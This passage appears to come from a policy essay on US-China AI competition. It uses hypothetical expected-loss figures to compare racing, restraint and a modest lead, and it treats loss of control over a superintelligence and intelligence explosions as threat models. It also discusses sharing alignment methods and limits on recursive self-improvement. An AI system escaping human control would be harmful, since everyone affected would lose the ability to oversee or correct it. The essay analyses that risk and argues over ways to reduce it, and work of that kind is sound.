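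Sharing alignment research would require less trust. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Shared alignment methods could reduce the danger whichever country reached superintelligence first, provided it took the time to use them. A government might still hold back methods that also made AI more capable.

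### Harms that differ in permanence

The harms from war, loss of control and foreign domination could last for very different lengths of time. Human extinction would be permanent. People would probably recover from most wars, though perhaps not from the worst. A rival's monopoly on AGI might end within decades or continue indefinitely.

Suppose that losing control of AI would destroy everything of value over the next 1,000 years, which counts as a loss of 100. A rival's monopoly that halved the value of life would count as 2.5 if it lasted 50 years and as 50 if it lasted the full 1,000. A war that destroyed 60 per cent of value for a century would count as 6. With war at 6 and the original probabilities, the break-even value of X is about 21, so the shorter monopoly favours restraint and the longer one favours racing.

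Someone who considered only the next 50 years would instead find racing less harmful in both cases, because either monopoly would count as 50 and the war as 60. For people who take the longer view, the case for racing depends heavily on whether a Chinese monopoly would last, not just on whether China might gain one.

AI surveillance and automated police could keep a regime in power far longer than past dictatorships lasted. But its ruling party could still split, or another country could rediscover the technology. The same tools could also make a dictatorship permanent in the United States.

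People disagree about how bad domination would be even when they agree on how long it would last. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The numerical comparison shows how officials could justify this. With X at 100, racing is less bad than holding back alone until its chance of losing control reaches about 25 per cent. But officials would be taking that risk for everyone, including people in countries outside the race who might have lived tolerably under either winner.

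Leaders who are unsure which outcome is worst have reason to avoid choices they cannot reverse. Frelinger and Mueller follow this principle when they recommend keeping future leaders' options open. In ordinary times the principle favours restraint, because a country that slows down can speed up again. During an intelligence explosion it would no longer clearly favour either restraint or racing, because a country that let its rival pull ahead might never get another chance to catch up.

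### A modest lead and a bid for monopoly

A country can try to stay ahead without trying to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for a contest with a clear goal, such as a decisive strategic advantage. Economic competition is not a race in this sense, because countries are not trying to be first to a particular level of output, and one that falls behind can catch up. A country has much less to fear from losing if the winner does not gain a decisive advantage.

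In theory, a modest lead looks like the best policy for a country acting alone. Suppose it carries a 3 per cent chance of war, a 7 per cent chance of losing control of AI and an 18 per cent chance of a rival monopoly. Its expected loss is then 8.8 + 0.18X, where X is the loss from a rival monopoly. This is lower than the expected loss from holding back alone if X is above about 9. It is also lower than the expected loss from an all-out race unless X is above 120, which would mean that a rival monopoly was worse than losing control of AI.

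A modest lead is harder to define. Bauschard notes that one country could have the best model while the other used AI more widely in its factories and schools. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He thinks a gap in capability matters mainly if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it launch cyberattacks that its rival can neither detect nor counter.

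Slow adoption could keep a lead modest for some time. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. An entire economy or army would need longer to make such changes.

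But IAPS warns that an intelligence explosion could quickly widen a small lead, so the lead would stay modest only if the leader chose to restrain the process. The law that Amodei proposed in November would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Beijing could verify these limits, they would help show that the United States was not seeking a monopoly. The outside evaluators in his plan could supply some of the evidence, but so far he has proposed them to reassure the public and governments at home.

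Beijing may also find it harder to tell a lead from a bid for monopoly. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were nearing AGI. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts already believe that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to share the aim of containing China. Beijing has little reason to believe that Washington wants only a modest lead as long as the American president talks about winning AI and his Treasury Secretary says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.
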